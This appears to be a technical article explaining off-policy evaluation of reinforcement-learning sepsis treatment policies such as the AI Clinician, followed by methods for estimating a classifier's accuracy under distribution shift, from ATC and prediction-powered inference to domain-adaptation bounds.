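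For each state and action, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each other state, leaving out moves that occurred fewer than five times. They converted these counts into a table of probabilities that serves as a simulated intensive care unit. The reward at the end of each record was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, discounted by 1% per step. The program then used reinforcement learning to calculate which action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

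Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy from different random selections of the Boston records and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit on the records left out of training. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US units. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions.

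Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough way to convert such values into a death rate m. If γ is the share of a reward that remains after each step and T is the number of steps,

value ≈ γ^T · (100 − 200m)

With γ = 0.99 and 14 steps (the average in the Boston records), the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, compared with an actual rate of 16.4% in the 128 units. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of less than 2%. That is hard to believe, because according to the 2018 paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop better sepsis treatments had failed.

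### One ratio for every decision

The weight of a record is the probability of its whole series of actions under the new policy, divided by the probability under the doctors' policy. The patient's responses cancel, as the users' clicks did for Bing, which leaves one ratio per decision:

weight = (new₁ / old₁) · (new₂ / old₂) · … · (new_T / old_T)

Here new_t and old_t are the probabilities of the action at step t, given the patient's state. Microsoft's software recorded the old probabilities, but doctors don't record theirs, so researchers have to estimate them from how often doctors chose each action in each state.

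Suppose the policy always recommends one action and doctors choose it half the time. The ratio is 2 when a doctor's choice matches the policy's and 0 when it doesn't. Over ten decisions, every choice matches in only 1 record in 1,024. That record gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get 0, so 10,000 records yield about ten usable ones.

More generally, let c be the average squared ratio at one decision. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the average squared weight is c^T and the effective sample size is about n / c^T. The ratio averages 1, so c is above 1 whenever the two policies differ. The variance therefore grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The table shows the effective sample size for 10,000 records. In its last row, the policy picks one of two actions 70% of the time and the doctors pick each action half the time, so c is 1.16.

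| | 1 decision | 5 | 10 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors follow fixed advice 90% of the time | 9,000 | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,501 |
| Doctors follow fixed advice 50% of the time | 5,000 | 313 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Policy picks one action 70% of the time | 8,621 | 4,761 | 2,267 | 691 |

For the test, Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy to take the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so no record has a weight of exactly zero. But with two actions and doctors who agree with the recommendation half the time, a record with one disagreement counts only 1/99 as much as a record with none. The effective sample size over ten decisions rises from about 10 to 12.

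They also used self-normalised weights, which keep the estimate between −100 and 100. But when few records are usable, the estimate is little more than the average outcome of those patients.

In the 128 units, doctors gave close to the recommended fluid dose about 36% of the time. If they had done so independently at each step, about three of the 79,073 records would have matched the recommended fluids over ten decisions. Matches are actually more common because agreement at one step makes agreement at the next more likely. A stable patient who needs no drugs at noon, for example, probably needs none at four o'clock either. The extra matching records therefore come largely from patients who were easy to treat.

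### Twenty-five usable records

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician paper's authors, tried this kind of evaluation on sepsis patients in MIMIC-III a few months before that paper appeared. They evaluated a similar policy of their own and did not soften it.

On average, 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 records. Both counts overstate the information in the data, because the nonzero weights are unequal.

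Plain weighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Self-normalised estimates were more realistic but too noisy to rank the policies with confidence. In one version, which also used a model of the patients, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors, but this advantage disappeared without the model.

The definition of the states also mattered a great deal. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points, keeping the data and the learning algorithm the same. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

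In a related check, the AI Clinician paper kept the policy fixed and estimated the doctors' probabilities from 500 different clusterings. The AI Clinician's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of them, so its advantage was unclear in about a third.

### Policies that score well by advising no treatment

In one comparison by Gottesman and colleagues, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to be the best policy. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a no-drug policy also beat the doctors in most of the 500 runs in the AI Clinician paper.

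For example, suppose the recorded variables put 900 mild patients and 100 severe ones in the same state. Doctors give drugs to all the severe patients and none of the mild ones.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths under the doctors' policy | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Deaths if nobody got drugs | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Deaths among untreated records | 5% | no records | 5% |

The weighted estimate for the no-drug policy is 5%, which makes that policy look better than the doctors' policy when it is worse. Using smaller states would help only if the variables differed between the two groups. Even then, the records would contain no untreated severe patients to learn from.

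Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. If it recommends a different treatment from the one doctors gave a very sick patient, and the patient dies, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the AI Clinician's.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, so it is not comparable with the others. They said that their own policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do, and would have recommended no drugs if the same bias had been strong. This shows that the two policies differ, but not that the patients whose care matched the AI Clinician's advice were as sick as the rest.

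The reply also argued that doctors' decisions overlapped enough with the policy's. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions in the training data matched the recommended action. This is reasonable support for evaluating a single decision. But if doctors agreed with the policy only 5% of the time at each of ten independent decisions, only about one record in 10 trillion would match it at all ten.

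Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the program and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while it recommended no treatment. The original team objected that this model was very different from theirs, built from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They are right that one patient under a different model is weak evidence about theirs. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept that needed prospective testing before use.

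The 2018 paper also offered as evidence that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between given and recommended doses for their learned policy, a random policy and a no-treatment policy. All three curves had the same U shape, with the fewest deaths where the doses matched. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap is mainly a sign that a patient was very sick. In its reply, the original team acknowledged that its own curves also counted a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect match.

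### Reducing the variance

Per-decision weights are the safest way to reduce the variance because they need no new assumption. If a policy earns a reward at every step, the analyst can multiply each reward by only the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, 10,000 records are equivalent to 5,000 for estimating the first reward, but still only about ten for the tenth. These weights help with diabetes, where each hour with normal blood sugar can earn a reward, but do little for sepsis, where the only reward comes at the end.

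A fitted value function avoids the product of ratios altogether. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected future reward for a patient in state s who gets action a at step t and then follows the new policy. The analyst starts with the last decision, where Q is the average outcome for each state and action, and works backwards:

Q_t(s, a) = average of [ reward + γ · Q_{t+1}(next state, policy's action there) ]

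The average covers every record in which doctors took action a in state s at that step, whatever they did before or after. In the ten-decision example, about 5,000 records are useful at each step, instead of ten records for the whole series.

The method in effect joins the start of one patient's record to the end of another's. This is valid only if the state contains everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. For example, if the state includes only the last dose of a vasopressor but the response depends on the total dose so far, the joined histories describe patients who could not exist. The analyst must also choose a form for Q, and a flexible model can be badly wrong about actions that doctors rarely took.

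In its reply, the 2018 team tested its table of transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. But this tested the table only on the source distribution, and it could be very accurate there and still be wrong about what would happen under different treatment. When Gottesman and colleagues used their own model of patients to evaluate their learned policy, the estimated value was about 70, although even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 if patients stayed for the usual 13 steps.

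A doubly robust estimate needs only one of the value function and the doctors' probabilities to be correct, but its correction uses the product of ratios again. With 25 usable records, the correction is too noisy to remove much of the model's bias.

Four-hour steps can also obscure the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure drops, a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one step, the record can show a drug given to someone with normal pressure. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that in real intensive care records, more than 70% of the paired glucose readings and insulin changes that fell within the same step ended up in the wrong causal order.

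They then trained policies on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients and ran each policy in the simulator. Fitted value functions predicted the results fairly well when the data kept their original timing. With two-hour or four-hour steps, they predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician that produced the data. The size of the error may be different for sepsis, but the same mechanism could apply, since the evaluation uses the same distorted records as the training. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got their best overall results with steps of one or two hours.

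*EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates sepsis policies on simulated patients and suggests that agreement between a simulator and a weighted estimate is stronger evidence than either alone. Such agreement gives some protection against errors in the simulator, but if both methods use records that omit the same cause of death, both can be wrong in the same direction.

### When the reasons for a decision are missing

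All of these estimates assume that the recorded history at every step includes everything that affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's survival. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a clear violation of this assumption. Doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, and the records do not label these cases. A program could learn that stopping the drug leads to death, or that very sick patients should get less of it.

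Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients by removing anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the record and died within the next 24 hours. This rule probably caught many of them, but it would miss patients who died later, and it partly selects patients by their outcome.

An analyst who doubts that the records include every relevant factor can calculate a range for the death rate under the policy. Without any assumption about the hidden factors, this range is too wide to be useful. For example, if 1 record in 1,024 follows the policy throughout, the other patients might all have lived or all have died under it, so the range spans 99.9 percentage points.

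A limit on the hidden factors gives a narrower range. Suppose the records suggest that doctors follow the policy half the time, but an unrecorded factor could multiply or divide the odds by up to Γ. The correct ratio at each decision then lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, and the larger figure is Γ times the smaller. Over T decisions, one record's correct weight could be Γ^T times another's. If a share d of the matching patients died, the worst cases put all the low weights on the deaths or all the high ones:

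d / (d + (1 − d)·Γ^T) ≤ death rate ≤ d·Γ^T / (d·Γ^T + 1 − d)

The table uses d = 20% and ignores sampling error.

| Limit on the hidden factor | 1 decision | 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1.1 | 18.5% to 21.6% | 8.8% to 39.3% |
| Γ = 1.5 | 14.3% to 27.3% | 0.4% to 93.5% |

A hidden factor that would barely matter for one decision can make the estimate almost meaningless over ten decisions. The analyst can narrow the range somewhat by requiring the correct weights to have the right average within each state. Under the stronger assumption that hidden factors affect only one decision, such as the first dose on arrival, the range for Γ = 1.5 stays at 14.3% to 27.3% however long the record is. That assumption would not hold for comfort care, which can change every later decision.

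Point estimates can also depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about the records. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving fluids with never giving them, using sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and an organ-failure score where lower is better. A method that did not account for hidden actions estimated scores of 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with overlapping intervals. A method that did account for them estimated 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals far apart.

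### Estimates and trials

Few of these policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of policies learned from existing data. Only three studies had tested the policies in a prospective human trial, and 45 relied entirely on past records.

The AI Clinician's advice was generally to give less fluid and more vasopressor. In 2019 its developers cited two small trials that seemed to support this. The closest measured result for that advice comes from Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), who randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to restricted fluids with early vasopressors or to more fluids with later vasopressors.

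| | Less fluid, early vasopressors | More fluid, later vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in first 24 hours | 1.1 litres | 2.2 litres |
| Received vasopressors in first 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died within 90 days | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid on the lungs | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The 95% interval for the restricted approach runs from 15% fewer deaths to 54% more. The 2018 estimate implied about 90% fewer deaths than under the doctors' policy. The trial did not test the AI Clinician, which tailors doses to individual patients already in intensive care, so tailoring might still help. But the trial provides no evidence that the overall shift in treatment would produce anything like the estimated benefit.

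Evaluations of later learned policies still rely on the kind of comparison that Gottesman and colleagues criticised. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that, in a validation group of nearly 11,000 patients, mortality was lower among those whose care matched an algorithm's recommendations. Mortality could be lower because the advice is good or because care matches it more often when patients are easier to treat.

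Imperial College London has planned a study of the AI Clinician running in real time in intensive care. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study as not yet recruiting, and Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* says it will have 64 participants, including the doctors who evaluate the system. A randomised trial would need about 110 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 17% to 2%, and more than 10,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 15%.

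## Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels from the new setting

The sepsis records showed which patients had died, but a clinic that starts using an image classifier with a new scanner often has only the new images, because labelling them correctly takes an expert's time. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues studied how well someone in this position can estimate the classifier's accuracy. They assumed access to the classifier, some labelled source data that it was not trained on, and unlabelled target inputs.

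Importance weights are one option, but they are hard to estimate for photographs. Most methods use the classifier's own confidence instead. A typical classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the target inputs. This estimate is usually too high, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

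### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, uses confidence only to sort inputs into two groups. The analyst first measures the classifier's error rate on the labelled source data, then finds the threshold t that puts the same share of source inputs below it:

share of source inputs with confidence below t = source error rate

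The estimate for the target uses the same threshold:

estimated target error = share of target inputs with confidence below t

Suppose there are ten source inputs and ten target inputs, with these confidences:

| | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52, 0.45 |

The classifier is wrong on the source inputs with confidence 0.90, 0.72 and 0.55, so its source accuracy is 70%. ATC sets the threshold at 0.75 so that three source inputs fall below it, to match the three errors. Five target inputs fall below 0.75, so ATC estimates a target accuracy of 50%.

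Average confidence would give an estimate of 73%. A third method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. Average confidence falls from 83% to 73%, so this method gives 60%. The three estimates use the same data but differ by up to 23 points.

ATC misidentifies which inputs the classifier gets wrong. In the source, it counts the input at 0.65 as an error, though the classifier was right, and the one at 0.90 as correct, though the classifier was wrong. These two mistakes cancel because ATC chooses the threshold so that they do. The target estimate is accurate if such mistakes also cancel in the target, which nobody can check without target labels.

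### The tests in 2022

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets, using target labels only to check the estimates. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The disagreement method trains the classifier twice with different random choices and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which the two copies disagree. The ATC column is for a version that replaces confidence with negative entropy, a score computed from all the class probabilities.

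| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 26 classes of object, subtypes seen in training | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| 26 classes of object, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, often by a wide margin. But its estimation error was 18 points when the target contained subtypes missing from training, as when a classifier learns the class "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. A classifier can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on such inputs.

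Labelled data from other shifts did not solve this problem. On a similar dataset of animals, the researchers used labelled targets with familiar subtypes to fit a line that converted difference of confidences into accuracy. On new subtypes, the line cut the average estimation error from 24 points to 13, but ATC had an error of 10 without one.

They also give a simple case in which ATC is exactly right in large samples. A classifier uses one feature that always indicates the label and another that usually does. All its errors, and all the inputs below the ATC threshold, come from inputs where the second feature is misleading. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of these misleading inputs, and they make up 10% of the source and 60% of the target, its error rises from 3% to 18%, and so does the share of inputs below the threshold. However, ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the reliable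 feature shrinks in the target.

### When target accuracy is identified

ATC and every other method that uses the same data must fail on some shifts. Garg and colleagues prove this for an analyst who knows the whole source distribution and the exact frequency of every target input. Such an analyst can identify the target accuracy of every possible classifier if and only if their assumptions leave a single possible label rule for the target.

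One direction is easy. A single label rule, combined with the known input frequencies, fixes the whole target distribution and therefore every classifier's error.

For the other direction, suppose two label rules r and r′ both satisfy the assumptions but give different chances of a yes for some inputs that occur in the target. Construct a classifier that answers no wherever r gives the higher chance of yes, and yes wherever r gives the lower chance. On each of these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under r than under r′. With T(x) for the frequency of input x in the target,

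error under r − error under r′ = Σ T(x) · |r(yes|x) − r′(yes|x)|

This is greater than zero, even though the analyst has the same data in both cases. This reasoning extends the two-worlds argument from the first section to any pair of label rules.

The theorem concerns all classifiers at once. For one particular classifier, the differences between two label rules might cancel and give the same accuracy, so its accuracy could be identified even though the label rule is not. ATC relies on an assumption of this kind about how the classifier's confidence relates to its errors.

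### One set of inputs, two error rates

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift leaves only one possible label rule, which is enough to identify the accuracy. But the answer depends on which assumption the analyst makes, as in the first section. Garg and colleagues give an example with two bell curves.

Suppose each input is a single number. In the source, half the inputs belong to class 0 and follow a bell curve centred on −1, and the other half belong to class 1 and follow a bell curve centred on +1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. In the target, 10% of inputs follow the first curve and 90% follow the second. A classifier that answers "class 1" whenever the input is above 1 has a source error of 26%.

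If this is label shift, class 1 now makes up 90% of the target, and its inputs have the same distribution as before. The classifier mislabels half of class 1 and 2.3% of class 0, so its error is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 2.3%, or about 45%.

Under covariate shift, an input with value x belongs to class 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), as in the source. Averaging the classifier's errors over the new inputs gives an error rate of 31%.

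| Explanation of the target inputs | Class 1 in the target | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 90% | 45% |
| Covariate shift | 72% | 31% |

Unlabelled inputs cannot show which of these rows applies. A method that estimates 45% is right in one case and 14 points off in the other. If the classifier's confidence grows with distance from its cutoff, ATC estimates 41%, which is wrong in both.

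The two error rates are equal for some classifiers, although Garg and colleagues state that they always differ. For example, with a cutoff of 0 instead of 1, the error is 16% under either explanation.

### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the importance weight of a labelled source point is the frequency of its class in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The target frequencies are unknown, but the classifier's answers reveal them. Let a be the share of class 1 inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1, and b the share of class 0 inputs that it assigns to class 1. Both come from the source and stay the same under label shift. If class 1 makes up a share q of the target, the classifier assigns a share m of target inputs to class 1, where

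m = q·a + (1 − q)·b, so q = (m − b) / (a − b)

In the example, a is 50%, b is 2.3% and m is 45.2%, which gives q = 90%. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for class 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for class 0, and the weighted source error is 45%. This step works even with a poor classifier, as long as a and b differ.

With more classes, the same idea gives a set of linear equations. Another method chooses the weights that make the observed target inputs most probable. It finds the correct weights in large samples if no class's input distribution is a combination of the other classes' distributions.

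You can't tell from these calculations whether the assumption is wrong. If the shift in the example was covariate shift, class 1 makes up 72% of the target, but the formula still returns 90%.

### Newer estimators

Researchers have since proposed many alternatives to ATC. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores that need no target labels and found that the best ones combine a classifier's confidence with how evenly its predictions are spread over the classes. A failing classifier often assigns most inputs to a few classes, and can do so with high confidence.

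Their best score was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. It is large when predictions are confident and varied. Across their tests of a fixed classifier on many target sets, it accounted for an average of 98% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89% for ATC. ATC did well with most classifiers but accounted for only 41% of the variation for one modern network on corrupted ImageNet images.

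To convert the nuclear norm into an estimate of accuracy, the researchers fitted a line relating the two on labelled images with artificial corruptions, so the estimate is good only if the new data fall on that line. The norm also became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, since a correct classifier's answers should then be spread unevenly across classes.

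Deng and colleagues used the scores to rank 45 models on Camelyon17, the tumour images on which the linear relation between old and new accuracy was weak. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for ATC.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, propose FRAP, which uses a second model. It runs CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text, on the same target images. It then rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the classifier's and combines the two, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. Each image's score is the agreement between the classifier and this combined prediction. As in ATC, a threshold chosen on source data turns the scores into an error rate.

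The table shows the average error of each estimate, in percentage points, for some of the 18 settings and across all 18. COTT is an earlier method based on how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to match a reference mix of classes.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COTT | FRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
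| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 26 classes of object, new subtypes | 19.5 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Average of all 18 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

FRAP has the lowest average, but its lead over COTT is tiny and no method is best in every case. On handwritten digits, the crudest method beats the others by more than ten points. Without target labels, a user couldn't tell which method to trust.

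The second model seems to contribute less than expected. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's.

An estimator's average error also varies between studies, so a published figure can't be used as a margin of error for a new classifier. On CIFAR-10 with natural shifts, ATC had an average error of about 3 points in the 2022 study and nearly 13 in the later study. The later study included classifiers saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference.

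### Medical images in October 2026

Medical datasets are often badly imbalanced, which is another problem for confidence-based methods. A classifier trained on many common skin lesions and few rare ones tends to mistake rare lesions for common ones, but seldom does the reverse. It is therefore overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one, and a single threshold for all its predictions cannot correct both errors.

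In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) published MOVAL, a tool that adjusts confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several adjusted scores. They tested it on skin lesions from seven outside collections, two deliberately imbalanced sets of everyday photographs, and scans of the heart, prostate and brain. For the scans, the model outlines an organ or lesion, and the F1 score measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's.

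| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, photographs and skin lesions | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| F1 score, photographs and skin lesions | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| F1 score, heart scans | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| F1 score, prostate and brain scans | 16.1 | 7.7 |

These are average errors in points. The researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, which may somewhat favor MOVAL, but the gains for scans are still large. For classification, estimates of the F1 score, which gives rare classes more influence than accuracy does, remain too rough for most decisions. On a set of photographs containing only the two rarest classes, adjusting confidence by class lowered the average error of the accuracy estimates from 27 points to 22.

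MOVAL is meant for changes in scanner, protocol or site. Li and colleagues tell users to make sure that labelling conventions and patient populations have not changed, and recommend labelling a small target sample if the shift could be more severe. Moving to a new hospital usually changes both the scanner and the patients, so many real uses would not fully meet these conditions.

### Bounds based on the distance between inputs

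Theorists have tried to limit how much worse the target error can be, instead of estimating it directly. The standard bound compares the classifier h with a family F of alternative classifiers. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives it in this form:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D measures how far apart the source and target input distributions are in ways that matter for h. It is the largest difference, over all classifiers f in F, between the share of target inputs on which h and f disagree and the share of source inputs on which they disagree, with the source share subtracted from the target share. D can be estimated without target labels. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in F achieves.

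The proof takes three steps. For any f in F, h can be wrong on a target input only if f is wrong or h and f disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of f plus the rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most D more than the rate in the source. And h and f can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + (source error of f + target error of f)

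and choosing the best f turns the bracket into λ.

In this example, 60% of source inputs are type A, which are always labeled no, and 40% are type B, which are always labeled yes. The target is half A and half B. The classifier h answers no to A and yes to B, so its source error is zero. F contains all four ways of answering yes or no to the two types. D is 10 percentage points, because a classifier in F that differs from h only on type B disagrees with it on 50% of target inputs and 40% of source inputs.

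| | Labels unchanged in target | Type B always no in target |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0% | 0% |
| Distance D | 10% | 10% |
| Joint error λ | 0% | 40% |
| Bound on target error | 10% | 50% |
| True target error | 0% | 50% |

The first two terms are the same in both columns, and only λ differs between the good classifier and the useless one. An analyst who has no target labels and reports only the first two terms is assuming that λ is small.

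A larger change in the inputs can make the bound useless even when λ is known. In the first section's example, where type B rises from 10% to 80% of inputs, D alone is 70 points. With λ included, the bound in the stable world is 120%, although the true error is 33%.

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) includes a table of such bounds, and about two thirds of the entries contain a term that cannot be estimated. Reweighting the source inputs does not solve the problem either. It can reduce D by bringing the two sets of inputs closer together, but Stavropoulos points out that it can also increase λ by any amount.

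### Learners that can decline

If a shift is too large for a useful guarantee, a method can report that instead of giving a number. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) built a practical version in *Suitability Filter*. They train a small model on labelled source data to predict whether each of a classifier's answers is right, using the classifier's confidence and similar signals. A statistical test then compares the average prediction on the target with the average on the test set. The filter returns "suitable" only if there is strong evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

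On satellite images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 points. Its limit on false approvals holds only if the predictions of correctness are accurate on average in both the source and the target. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be ensured without assumptions about the shift.

Testable learning with distribution shift is a theoretical framework for the same idea. A learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and either returns a classifier or rejects. In the standard version, two conditions must hold with high probability. If the learner accepts, its classifier's target error is at most

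λ + (lowest source error in F) + ε

where ε is a small allowance. And if the inputs have the same distribution in source and target, the learner must accept. Without this second condition, a learner could meet the first by always rejecting.

The learner can accept even when the target error is high. Suppose source and target both have 60% type A and 40% type B, but B's label has changed from yes to no. The inputs are identical, so the learner has to accept. A classifier that fits the source perfectly is wrong on 40% of the target. The guarantee still holds, because λ is also 40%. The learner tests only whether the inputs have shifted in a way that matters, so its user has to judge whether the labels have changed.

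### The multiaccuracy result of November 2026

The standard guarantee is also weak when the source and target are the same. If the best classifier in F errs 10% of the time, λ is 20%, because it counts that error twice. The guarantee then allows an error of 30% plus ε, while the bound from ordinary learning theory is 10% plus ε.

Stavropoulos removes one of the three terms by changing what the learner tries to minimise. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is the largest value, over all f in F, of

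(share of target inputs on which h and f disagree) − (source error of f)

This quantity needs no target labels, so a learner can minimise it directly. Since h is wrong on a target input only if f is wrong or they disagree,

target error of h ≤ shift multiaccuracy error of h + λ

A learner that makes the first term smaller than ε guarantees an error of at most λ + ε, which is 20% plus ε in this example. Stavropoulos also shows that an efficient learner of this kind can be converted into one that achieves the ordinary error of 10% plus ε when there is no shift.

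A less accurate classifier can have a better guarantee. Suppose every input looks the same, 90% of labels are yes, and F contains only "always yes" and "always no". A classifier that says yes at random 90% of the time has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero, because it disagrees with each alternative exactly as often as that alternative is wrong. Its guaranteed error is therefore 20%, compared with 30% for "always yes". Without a shift, however, it errs 18% of the time, compared with 10% for "always yes".

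For classifiers that split inputs with a flat boundary, when the d input features follow a bell curve in the source, the running time of known methods for the standard version grows roughly as d^(1/ε²). Stavropoulos proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, the running time for the new version must grow at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. The guarantee still includes the joint error λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case.

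### What a few hundred target labels buy

The most direct solution is to label some target inputs. With 400 randomly drawn inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.8 points, whatever has changed between source and target. That is just enough to separate an error of 31% from one of 45% in the bell-curve example. For a classifier that is right about 75% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 4.2 points.

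The unlabelled inputs can then help. Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. To estimate accuracy, the analyst first needs a rule, fitted on other data, that predicts how likely the classifier is to be right on each input. The estimate is

accuracy on labelled inputs + ω · (average prediction for all inputs − average prediction for labelled inputs)

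where ω is a weight chosen from the data. Suppose the classifier is right on 300 of the 400 labelled inputs, or 75%. The predictions average 82% for those inputs but 80% for all inputs, so the labelled sample was slightly too easy. With ω = 1, the estimate is 73%. Like the difference estimator for surveys, it stays accurate on average even if the predictions are poor.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, with the best ω, the variance is never higher than with the labels alone. For n labelled and N unlabelled inputs, their result means that the variance is multiplied by

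1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and whether the classifier was actually right. The table uses 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled inputs, and an accuracy of 75%.

| Correlation ρ | Margin | Labels that would give the same margin alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points | 400 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 points | 439 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 points | 530 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 points | 1,074 |

The gain is small unless the predictions are good, and a shift that disrupts the link between confidence and correctness lowers ρ. But bad predictions now only widen the interval, whereas with ATC they would make the accuracy estimate wrong.

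Zou and colleagues extend the method to true and false positive rates and the AUC. They also have versions for when the labelled inputs are distributed differently from the unlabelled ones. These versions assume that the label rule is the same in both. Labelling a random sample of the target removes the need for that assumption, but labelling only the clearest images does not.

### Guarantees for every class

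A few labels can also restore a guarantee for prediction sets, the lists of plausible labels described in the first section. The analyst scores each labelled target input by how badly its true label fits the classifier's prediction, then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff for a 90% guarantee is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. The list for a new input contains every label that scores at or below the cutoff. With as few as nine labelled inputs, the list contains the true label at least 90% of the time, averaged over inputs and over the random choice of the nine.

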